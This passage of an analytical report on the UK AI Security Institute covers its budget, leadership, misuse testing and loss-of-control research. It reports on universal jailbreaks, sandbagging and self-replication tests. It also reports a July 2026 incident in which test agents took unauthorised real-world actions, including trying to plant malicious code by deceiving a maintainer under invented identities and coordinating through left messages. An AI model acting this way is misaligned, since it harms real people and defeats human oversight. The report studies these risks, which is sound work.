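| 2023 | Initial £100 million for the taskforce | One frontier AI researcher in June | Ian Hogarth, chair |
| 2024 | Promise to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year | More than 30 in May | Oliver Ilott, director |
| 2025 | £240 million allocated for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | – | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont from the autumn |
| 2026 | £66 million a year, according to the institute; £120 million more announced in October | More than 100 | Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete from August |

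### Staff and grants

The institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and, according to DSIT, over 100 technical staff by the time of the 2025–26 report. That suggests the team roughly tripled in about two years, although "researchers" and "staff" may not cover quite the same jobs. The figures exclude people who work on policy, operations and strategy, and they don't show how much of the growth came after February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies.

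Grants let the institute influence outside research. In 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 a project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The announcement presented the fund as a matter of national security, but the fund invited work on protecting critical systems from failure as well as on preventing misuse. By late 2026 the institute's website advertised more than £15 million in grant funding. The website didn't break down the total by subject, so the figure doesn't show how much went to the Alignment Project, the institute's fund for outside research on alignment.

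The policy on computing power stayed the same. The founding paper promised the institute priority access to the government's AI Research Resource, a group of powerful computers for British researchers. The institute still lists priority access among its advantages, and values that resource and a related supercomputing programme at over £1.5 billion. It shares this equipment with others, so the £1.5 billion should not be counted as part of its budget.

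### The people in charge

Hogarth has chaired the institute since it opened, but its founding director, Ilott, left in autumn 2025 to become the department's interim director general for AI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, who had been in charge of AI at GCHQ, replaced him. Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, had become the Prime Minister's AI adviser that August.

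MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* took Beaumont's appointment as a sign that the institute was moving towards security and defence and "away from safety". His background fits that reading, but the institute already had a connection to GCHQ, whose director had sat on its advisory board since 2023. Beaumont was also only an interim director, and stayed for less than a year.

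In August 2026, Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete succeeded him as director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who had helped to set up the institute. He was still director at the end of November.

Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. UKTN wrote that both men would "join" the institute, but Burnikell was already there. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* page, he was Head of Safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and later ran the institute's research unit. The renamed institute's leadership therefore still included the person who had been responsible for safety before the institute existed.

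The research directors are a better guide to what the institute studies than its head is. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reported Irving's appointment as research director in February 2024. By late 2026 the institute listed two research directors, Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, who had worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms. Irving was not listed, but may not have left the institute. Summerfield had been hired to study harms to society, so the promotion suggests that the institute had not abandoned the subject. However, Summerfield had also taken on crime by then, and a research director's background doesn't show how the teams divide their time.

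### The missing breakdown

None of these figures shows how much money or staff time each subject receives. A chart in DSIT's annual report divides the department's spending of about £15.5 billion among its main budget areas and public bodies. The institute has no separate entry, probably because it was a directorate of the department and not a public body in its own right. At £66 million, it would have made up less than 0.5% of the total. DSIT put the institute's work under the heading "technology you can trust", but its only indicator for that heading was a survey of how many adults had come across harmful material online.

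Totals can also hide a change in priorities. Suppose that three of 30 technical staff worked on harms to society in 2024, and six of 100 did so in 2026. The team would have doubled while its share of technical staff fell from 10 to 6 per cent. These figures would support both a minister's claim that the work had grown and a critic's claim that it mattered less.

The government could settle most of the dispute about the remit by publishing the institute's spending and full-time staff for each research team in every financial year since 2023–24, with grants divided by subject. It would also need to say how many people worked on bias before February 2025. If nobody did, the institute dropped only planned work, as Kyle's account suggests. If several people did and then moved to other work, the remit narrowed in practice as well as on paper.

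The government could publish most of this without revealing secrets by combining the chemical, biological and cyber teams into one figure for misuse. The published figures would still be incomplete if intelligence and defence officials contribute to classified tests while other organisations pay their salaries, because their time would not appear in the institute's budget.

Comparisons will probably become harder, because the institute's move to the Cabinet Office puts its future spending in a different department's accounts. Select committees can ask for the missing figures, but they may have to wait. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had requested a meeting with the institute almost two months earlier and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

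## Testing for chemical, biological, cyber and criminal misuse

Outsiders have no figures for each subject, so they have to judge the institute's priorities by its published work. Misuse is a good place to begin because the institute published test results on it under both names.

### How the institute tests a model

Institute staff can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. They usually have access for a short time, and the version they test may have fewer safeguards than the public one. Fewer safeguards make testing easier, because staff can learn little about a model's knowledge of toxins if it refuses to answer questions about them.

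US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the American and British AI safety institutes, described the routine in their technical report on OpenAI's o1 model. Staff tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and read the records to find faults in their own set-up. They fixed these faults, ran the full set, fixed any that remained and ran everything again. Their copy of o1 had trouble using software tools, which can make a model seem to lack knowledge it has, so they gave it simple ways to recover from errors.

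The simplest tests are sets of questions. For its May 2024 results, AISI used more than 600 questions that experts had written privately, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Scientists with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question, with web search and up to an hour for each. A language model marked the replies. It hardly ever accepted an answer that human markers had rejected, but it often disagreed with them about partly correct ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the language model and the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human markers.

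Answering questions is very different from doing the work, so staff also set models longer tasks. In biology, a model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure, and marking software scores them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. The institute checked a selection of the instructions in a real laboratory to make sure the scores were meaningful.

In cyber tests, the model acts as an agent. Software runs the model's commands on an isolated computer, returns the output and prompts it for the next command, until the model finds a hidden piece of text called a flag or runs out of attempts. The largest tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete a long series of steps without help.

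The institute runs human uplift studies to measure how much a model helps a person, which none of the tests above do. Some novices get a model, others get only the internet, and staff compare how well the two groups do. These studies come closest to testing what worries governments, but they take much longer than running a set of questions overnight.

Staff test a model's safeguards separately by posing as attackers and trying to make it answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They record how often it complies and how much effort that takes. In 2024 they also checked whether the model's answers were still correct after an attack, since an attack that ruins the answers is less useful to a criminal.

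The developer gets the detailed findings on its own model, before release if the timing allows. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* gives the company's account of this exchange. Anthropic gave both governments' testers several early versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic used to improve the filters. For a long time, the public learned much less. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in December 2025 that it had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

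A high score in these tests does not prove that a model is dangerous. Somebody planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must avoid getting caught. No question set measures those things. US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading their o1 results as a sign of whether the model was safe or fit for release. Low scores are not reassuring either, because the institutes spent far less on each task than human labour would have cost, and a determined user could spend more.

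### The results of 2024

The May 2024 tests covered five models, which AISI identified only by colours. On the chemistry and biology questions, most of them did about as well as human experts. They were much worse at hacking. AISI gave them 83 competition problems for high-school students and 12 for university students, with three attempts at each, and wrote ten more of its own. The best models solved more than half of the school problems but hardly any of the university ones.

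In spring 2024, the leading models had the scientific knowledge of a PhD holder and the hacking skills of a bright teenager, but their safeguards were weak. Of the four models whose safeguards AISI tested, one complied with up to 28% of its private harmful questions without any attack. When staff used simple attacks, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five tries.

That autumn the institute and its American counterpart tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They worked in parallel, each using its own tasks. The British institute's cyber test set had 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Experts had graded each challenge by the skill it required, on a scale from "technical non-expert" to a level needing the resources of a powerful state. Only two challenges were at expert level, and none were higher. An "apprentice"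 on this scale has one to three years of professional experience.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| American: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

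The British and American cyber tests ranked the models in opposite orders. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the new model scored higher than the comparison models on the British tasks and slightly lower on the American ones. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the new model scored lower on the British tasks and higher on the American ones. Some of this is noise, because the British set had only 13 apprentice-level tasks and the ten-point gap between o1 and the best comparison model amounts to about one task. That comparison model was the same upgraded Claude, which had scored 36% a month earlier and now scored 46%. A change in the testers' software or scoring could have produced that rise without any change in the model. The o1 technical report also gives inconsistent figures for o1 itself,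 46% in the introduction and 36% in the results.

Both institutes found that they could routinely get round the safeguards on the version of Claude they tested. They did not test o1's safeguards. They tested both models on biology, but only the American institute published its findings. Claude mostly did worse than human experts on multiple-choice research questions, though with specialist software it sometimes did better. The British institute withheld its biology findings "at this time", which makes it hard to tell from publications alone how much biological work it was doing.

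### Chemistry and biology after the renaming

AISI published its first large set of biology figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, ten months after it changed its name. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 unnamed models. It first covers two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience answered 38% of the biology questions and 48% of the chemistry questions correctly. Models first passed the human score in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than the human score, or about 61% correct.

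Models had also become better than experts at troubleshooting, which means advising on why an experiment has gone wrong. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the human baseline of 44%. Photographs of laboratory work were harder for models to interpret, but in mid-2025 models outperformed the experts at this too.

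In late 2024, AISI first saw a model produce feasible laboratory instructions. Models were less reliable at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. With access to databases, they could find the sequences they needed, but they still failed to assemble the whole design in the right order.

The uplift result matters most for misuse. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible ones, compared with people who had only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). AISI did not give the underlying success rates, which would differ by less than a factor of 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the model would have been about 54%.

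Even with feasible instructions, a novice may fail to carry out an experiment. AISI reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model to consult, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers, and the second finding may partly reflect that more motivated participants asked more questions. The results show that models can help with practical laboratory work as well as written instructions, but they don't establish how close a novice with a model would get to making a weapon, which would be far harder than the tasks AISI has described.

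In October 2026 AISI published two more biology studies, both about preventing misuse of specialised biological models. In one, staff found that removing hazardous material from the training data of freely available protein models made them safer without much damage to harmless uses, but further training could undo the protection. The other tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original achieves less.

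### Stronger safeguards that still break

By December 2025 AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. In that respect nothing had improved since May 2024, but at least some models had become much harder to break. AISI measured how long an expert needed to extract answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took ten minutes, while the later one took more than seven hours and required an attack that nobody had used before.

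That fortyfold difference applies to the most heavily defended subject on one of the best-defended models. AISI found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects, and simple, publicly available attacks worked on some recent models. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and developers' effort seemed to matter far more.

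AISI cautioned that, for all of these figures, compliance alone is a poor measure of the danger, because a model that complies with a harmful request may give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

### Cyber tests and the jump of 2026

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023, and that the best completed half two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do at least one task normally requiring more than ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Models still struggled on a cyber range with nine flags, where they increasingly found the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two.

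AISI also showed how much such scores depend on how the tester sets up the model. Staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and its success rate on their practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up needed about 13% of the computing budget that an unimproved one needed to reach the same success rate.

The estimates were out of date within months. In February 2026 the institute put the doubling time at 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend. The doubling time refers to the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time within a fixed limit on text, a definition quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute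 later found that raising such limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. A year earlier, no model could do any of them. Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes those estimates. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, with no defenders or security monitoring in place. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*,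 reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, three times.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, which suggests that two companies had sharply improved their models' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some people instead suspected hype, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch had caused no catastrophe.

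The institute responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the aim is to take control of the research systems. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

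| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, from 10 to 13 November, before its release and despite that autumn's access dispute. De Zoete wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which he and his colleagues had not seen models do in a range before.

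The institute itself listed most of the test's substantial caveats. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. Staff had switched off the models' safeguards. No human or AI was monitoring the network and responding to alarms. Some of Windows' protections were off because they did not work in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network was small and tidy, with no cloud services or real users, which could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company's. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

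Even with those reservations, a company that relies on good basic defences without active monitoring has reason to worry. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber ability.

OpenAI can refuse customers, monitor them and restrict its models, but nobody can do this once someone has downloaded an open model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones on its cyber tasks. The open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a gap of that size held for harder tests such as Zero Energy, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by spring or summer 2027. This estimate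 rests on only two recent models, so it is a rough guide to how long defenders have to prepare.

The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI described the results as preliminary, partly because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. These studies are the clearest sign that staff followed Kyle's instruction to test models from any country. They are also public, although Kyle had said in Munich that such results would go to allies.

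### What the criminal misuse team has produced

The team that Kyle announced in 2025 has published little by comparison. Its early public work on crime consisted of the test of compliance with criminal requests in the May 2025 research agenda and that summer's article on future crimes. AISI's list of posts has two later items on crime. A December 2025 post describes how the institute works with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An early 2026 post introduces a way to measure how much text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This improves on the 2025 test, which used single questions, but still omits the cloned voices and faked video that make AI fraud distinctive.

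On the public record, crime is the smallest of the institute's misuse subjects, and the only one that ministers created. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the criminal misuse team was set up, has no results on fraud, radicalisation or abuse imagery. This may be because police and Home Office partners want the findings kept private, because research on abuse imagery faces strict legal limits that hacking tests do not, or because a new team needs time.

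### Whether the new name explains the change

AISI's list of posts runs from February 2024 to late October 2026 and allows a rough comparison. The table classifies each post based on its title and one-line summary. It excludes research on models misbehaving, even when that research used a cyber test.

| Main subject of post | February 2024 to renaming | Renaming to end of 2025 | January to October 2026 |
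|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Several kinds of misuse | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All misuse posts | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| All posts | 25 | 31 | 41 |

Misuse made up 24% of posts before the renaming, 23% in the rest of 2025 and 29% in 2026. Reclassifying a few debatable posts could erase the rise, and a post may represent a week's work or a year's. But the share did not rise in the ten months after February 2025, when some increase ought to have appeared if ministers had turned the institute towards misuse that month.

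AISI's cyber work outgrew its work on chemistry and biology, with eight posts to two in 2026, and Zero Energy followed in December. The timing fits advances in the models better than it fits the renaming. The first of those cyber posts appeared about a year after the renaming, and most came during or after the spring in which Mythos Preview finished a range that no model had finished before. AISI then built Zero Energy because the earlier ranges had become too easy. It had planned this kind of work before it was renamed. In May 2024, it wrote that it was developing long cyber tasks in realistic settings and studying how much models help people in chemistry and biology, in both cases with government experts.

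But rising ability cannot be the whole explanation, because models had overtaken experts on biology questions by early 2024 and no burst of biology posts followed. Secrecy probably accounts for much of that difference. The institute withheld its biology findings on both models in 2024, and it keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks private. Cyber tests are also easier to repeat, because a computer can check whether a model has found a flag, while an experiment with living cells takes people, a laboratory and weeks of work. In the findings AISI published in December 2025, the chapter on the main domains had five charts on chemistry and biology and three on cyber, which suggests that biology had not become a minor subject.

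The crime team is different because the 2024 test results gave no reason to create it. No published measurement showed models suddenly becoming better at fraud, and ministers announced the team together with the new name. The renaming may also partly explain the tests of foreign models, although the rise of DeepSeek would have been a reason to test them under any name.

To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know when managers moved people onto cyber work. The new remit is the more likely cause if they did so in the spring of 2025, before the jump in ability, while the jump is more likely if they did so after models began to finish the ranges. It would also help to know how many unpublished chemical and biological tests the institute ran each year. British ministers did not set the priorities of independent testers or AI companies, so if those groups turned to cyber at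 the same time and to the same extent, the institute would probably have done so even if it had remained the AI Safety Institute.

The clearest test of whether the institute follows model capabilities or ministers' priorities would come if the two differed, for example if progress in hacking slowed while models suddenly advanced in fraud or biology. An institute that follows capabilities would move staff to the advancing field, whatever ministers were emphasising in their speeches.

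## Whether work on loss of control shrank or grew

After the renaming, the institute hired people to research loss of control, raised money for that research and, in November 2026, wrote to the Prime Minister about loss of control. This is evidence against the Center for AI Policy's worry, in February 2025, that an institute devoted to "security" would look for criminals and hostile states and neglect systems that go wrong by themselves. It is harder to tell whether loss of control became a larger or smaller share of the institute's work, because work on other subjects was growing too.

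### Ability and inclination

In its 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute included two dangers under "autonomous systems": misuse of AI that escalates out of control, and systems that take harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". Some of its tests measure the abilities a system would need to escape oversight, such as copying itself to another computer or doing AI research without help. These tests cover AI research because a system that could improve itself might outgrow the safeguards built for an earlier version.

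Other tests measure inclination, which means how often a model acts against its instructions when nobody has asked it to. For example, a model might be able to copy itself when told to but never try it otherwise. A model that often disobeys but can do very little is a nuisance. The serious danger comes from a system that has the ability, the inclination and the opportunity.

Staff test a model's ability by telling it to do the dangerous thing in a safe setting and giving it good tools. They test its inclination by setting an ordinary task in which breaking a rule would help, then watching what the model does. In this second kind of test, they have to set the task without mentioning the forbidden act.

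Inclination is much harder to measure, partly because a test can miss rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still get through 100 runs without misbehaving about one time in twenty. Over a million uses, that model would misbehave about 30,000 times. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. And a model that never breaks rules in one kind of task may break them in another, so no single number can describe its inclination.

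A model with bad inclinations can also make tests of ability unreliable by deliberately doing worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The model would get a low score, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

### From simple agent tasks to a research programme

In the autonomy tests the institute published in May 2024, two models could finish short tasks, such as simple software problems, but could not plan and carry out longer series of actions. Its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn included software engineering, which is part of AI research. These tests measured ability. What models were inclined to do was a less urgent question when none could have got far without human help, although the taskforce had already brought in Apollo Research to look for deception.

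AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published in March 2025, a month after Kyle's speech, is the clearest statement of what the renamed institute planned to do about loss of control. It describes technical work on both misuse and loss of control. The institute was hiring for a Safeguards Analysis team to work on misuse, and for Control and Alignment teams to work on loss of control. Its managers probably would not have given two of the three teams to loss of control if ministers had told them to concentrate on misuse.

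AISI also wrote that, after spending the previous year building tests, it would now "scale-up" research on reducing the risks, because the gap between what models can do and the measures for containing them was "growing fast". These plans are good evidence that work on loss of control was expanding in early 2025, but poor evidence that the renaming caused the expansion, since managers probably began planning the teams before February. AISI did not say how many people each team would hire.

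AISI wanted an alignment team as well as a control team because it thought that control methods, which limit the damage a hostile system can do, would stop being reliable once systems became too capable for human auditors to keep up. More capable systems would therefore need to have the right aims to begin with, and nobody knew how to ensure that.

### The Alignment Project

The institute responded mainly by funding outside researchers to work on the problem. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with about £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. By March 2026 the fund could distribute up to £27 million, according to Narayan, who described it to Parliament as a "funding consortium" for foundational research.

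The March 2025 plans set out the problems the institute wanted outside researchers to solve, including how to train a model on work too difficult for people to check. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, but a person who cannot follow a long proof or a huge computer program may reward an answer that only looks right. In one proposed solution, called debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Its supporters hope the judge will notice a flaw more easily when the opposing system points it out.

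Another problem is the mistakes that remain after training. Suppose a model behaves well in 999 cases out of 1,000. Most of the bad cases will do little harm if they are scattered at random, but the high average gives no protection if they all fall in situations where misbehaviour would let the model avoid correction. AISI wanted research on looking inside models to rule out this pattern. Seth and Sankarapu argued in 2026 that testers who only observe behaviour cannot detect hidden objectives, and by then the institute had been seeking work on that gap for a year.

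The institute was also interested in how to get an AI system to perform at its best when it helps people supervise another AI system, since an assistant that performed below its ability would let errors through. It also wanted ways to test whether alignment methods work. In one approach, called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on a task they don't understand well, and experts then check the result. The non-experts stand in for future humans who will have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

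Many developers hope that AI systems will eventually do much of the alignment research. AISI thought this might be feasible for some parts of the problem but that obstacles could prevent it for others, and it wanted researchers to find out which. The question became more pressing in 2026, as companies gave AI systems a larger share of their ordinary research.

The £27 million Alignment Project is more than five times the size of the £5 million Challenge Fund, which covers several kinds of security research. But the money is the consortium's, so the total shows how much research the institute can get funded and is a poor measure of how much of its own budget it spends on alignment. Some of the funders also make the models that the institute tests, and their donations give it one more reason to stay on good terms with them.

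Narayan's account of the fund came in a written answer on 5 March 2026. A member had asked how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan replied that models could behave "in unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts took the resulting danger seriously. He gave no formal definition and did not mention other departments. He confirmed that the institute was studying both abilities that could help AI evade human control and the "propensity" of models to act in misaligned ways.

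### Growing ability, and no sign of inclination

AISI published its first large set of results on loss of control in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sometimes sandbag (deliberately underperform) when staff told them to. But staff had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate or sandbag.

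The 60% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the tests covered separate steps in simplified conditions. To spread across the internet, a system would have to complete a series of steps while people tried to stop it. If a successful escape took five steps and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. The speed of the increase is more worrying, because a 90% chance at each step would raise that to 59%.

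The absence of spontaneous attempts was reassuring, but staff had tested only the situations they had thought of. Seven months later, behaviour close to what they had been looking for appeared in a test they had designed for another purpose.

### The unsanctioned actions of July 2026

In July 2026 the institute's cyber staff were comparing an existing simulated network with a new one by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that in ten of the runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions.

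| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and had depended on alert humans.

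Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate is not a reliable measure of how inclined it is to misbehave. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and the runs were not independent, since some agents built on what others had done. The conditions were also unusual. Staff had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had to break out of the isolated test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agents believe they could not solve the task in the intended way. Staff had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because they had not thought it necessary.

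Those conditions explain much of the behaviour, but AISI wrote that they do not explain all of it, since in some runs agents went beyond their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, or how far they thought they were in a fictional exercise. The harm to victims would be the same either way, but an agent that believes the people it is deceiving are imaginary is less worrying than one that knows they are real.

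This incident was probably not a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were. The institute ran the test, and its account embarrasses the institute at least as much as Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

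The institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and no agent resisted, so the finding falls short of demonstrating loss of control. But in the Hugging Face case the same month, OpenAI's agents got past limits the company had placed on them, partly by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to Onwurah's letter to Narayan, which the House of Commons published.

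Counting projects by subject would have missed all this, because the institute's best evidence of models acting against their operators' wishes came from a cyber test, which most people would file under misuse. The institute had also been studying loss of control directly. In the week before the alert, it published one post on models cheating in its evaluations and another on its attempts to find weaknesses in the systems AI companies use to monitor AI internally. For the second, companies had to let the institute's staff examine their defences, which goes well beyond testing a finished model.

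### The letter to Burnham

Four months after the incident, the institute's leaders, De Zoete and Burnikell, raised the subject with Prime Minister Burnham in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. His office published it the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee.

Their main concern was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the letter's warning that AI able to improve itself without human help had come "a lot closer" in the past few months. To show the pace of change, the directors cited their shrinking estimates of how long AI takes to double the length of the cyber tasks it can complete.

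AISI's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains how the process could work. AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If better AI does more of the research, and that research produces better AI, progress could become self-reinforcing. The institute uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the point at which the cycle needs no humans.

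The institute saw two dangers in this. First, progress could become too fast for anyone to measure a new model's abilities, assess the risks and test the safeguards before the next model arrived. Second, as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence over the next, so a hidden flaw in one model's aims might pass to its successors with fewer people able to notice. AISI also said in the primer that nobody knows how far or how fast this will go, and that there are reasons progress could slow.

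The institute's directors told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. The techniques may still work, but a government deciding whether to let development continue unchecked would want evidence that they will.

They concluded, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

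Other evidence from that autumn suggests that the uncertainty was real. Anthropic commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two, and that AI help with code accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI added roughly 0.8 of a year's progress. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public.

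AI did much worse when researchers asked it to carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which leading models tried to invent a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best technique achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. The comparison involved only one human technique, and models were improving quickly.

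The two results are compatible. AI can save researchers a great deal of time on code and experiments without being able to replace them, and the companies could be getting closer to recursive self-improvement without being near it. The letter's wording, "a lot closer", fits this evidence, and the letter gives no date or probability.

Burnham used stronger language. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that he told the committee "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI. But he also read out the directors' conclusion, including its admission of uncertainty, and said he did not want to be alarmist. The Straits Times reports that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and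 planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

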